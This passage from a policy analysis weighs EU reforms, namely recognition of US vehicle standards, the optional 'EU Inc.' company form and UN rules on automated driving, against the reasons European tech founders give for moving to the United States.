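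Recognising American standards is also the reform most likely to affect where companies build things. If the EU accepted those standards only for cars made in the United States, as Korea does, Tesla would have a reason to import cars instead of building them near Berlin. Road safety groups, including ETSC, oppose recognition because American standards lack the EU's tests of how badly the front of a car injures a pedestrian. The EU could avoid most of these problems by recognising American standards for parts such as lights and seat belts while still requiring approval of driving software.

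### The 28th regime and the reasons founders give

The Commission's most direct response to founders who leave is a new, optional form of company that would follow the same rules in every member state. It is unrelated to vehicle regulation. People call it the 28th regime because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems of company law. In January 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, named it EU Inc. and promised that founders could register one online within 48 hours. It needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

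| What founders and investors complain about | Which reform would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Investors prefer American companies | The 28th regime, in part | Delaware's record of court decisions, and American tax relief on shares |
| Too little European capital for growth | None of these | Savings in bank deposits, and few large funds |
| American customers buy earlier and pay more | None of these | The whole problem |
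| Rules differ between EU countries | The 28th regime for company law, UN Regulation 185 for vehicles | National employment law, most taxes, traffic law and operating permits |
| Driving features wait for approval | The DCAS amendments and a higher limit on driverless vehicles | Approval before sale |

Under the 28th regime, an American fund would not have to learn Estonian or Portuguese company law before investing there, and founders might no longer need notaries. But a new European company form would start without Delaware's long record of court decisions, and if national courts applied it, their interpretations might differ. An investor choosing between the two in 2028 would probably still ask for a Delaware company.

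The 28th regime would also do little for founders who move for access to markets, one of the two main reasons in the EIB's interviews. A founder who needs to meet buyers in New York has to go there whether the parent company is European or American. The regime might still reduce one kind of partial relocation, in which a startup sets up an American parent only to satisfy investors. That would keep more parent companies in Europe but move few jobs, because the engineers mostly stay there already.

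How much an automated driving company would gain from the reforms depends on what it sells. Vay would gain almost nothing from the UN rules, because a remote human drives its cars and each country regulates remote driving separately. Wayve would gain more, because one approval under Regulation 185 could cover most of the countries outside North America and China where its carmaker customers sell. That makes it easier for Wayve to stay in London, since it would not need a base in each market to win approval there.

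Foreign developers would gain in the same way. A Chinese company with a safety case for its home standard will have much of the evidence a European authority wants. Since 2025 a US federal rule has barred Chinese driving software on security grounds, so Europe is the largest rich market still open to developers such as Pony.ai and WeRide. Common rules could bring robotaxis to European cities sooner while making it harder for European startups to compete at home.

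Common rules also impose fixed costs. A safety management system, outside audits and a validated simulator cost about the same for ten cars as for 3,000. Volkswagen and Waymo can spread that cost over many cars, but a startup with one prototype cannot. The SELF DRIVE Act would put some of this burden on small American firms too, narrowing the gap between the continents by making it harder to start a driverless car company in the United States.
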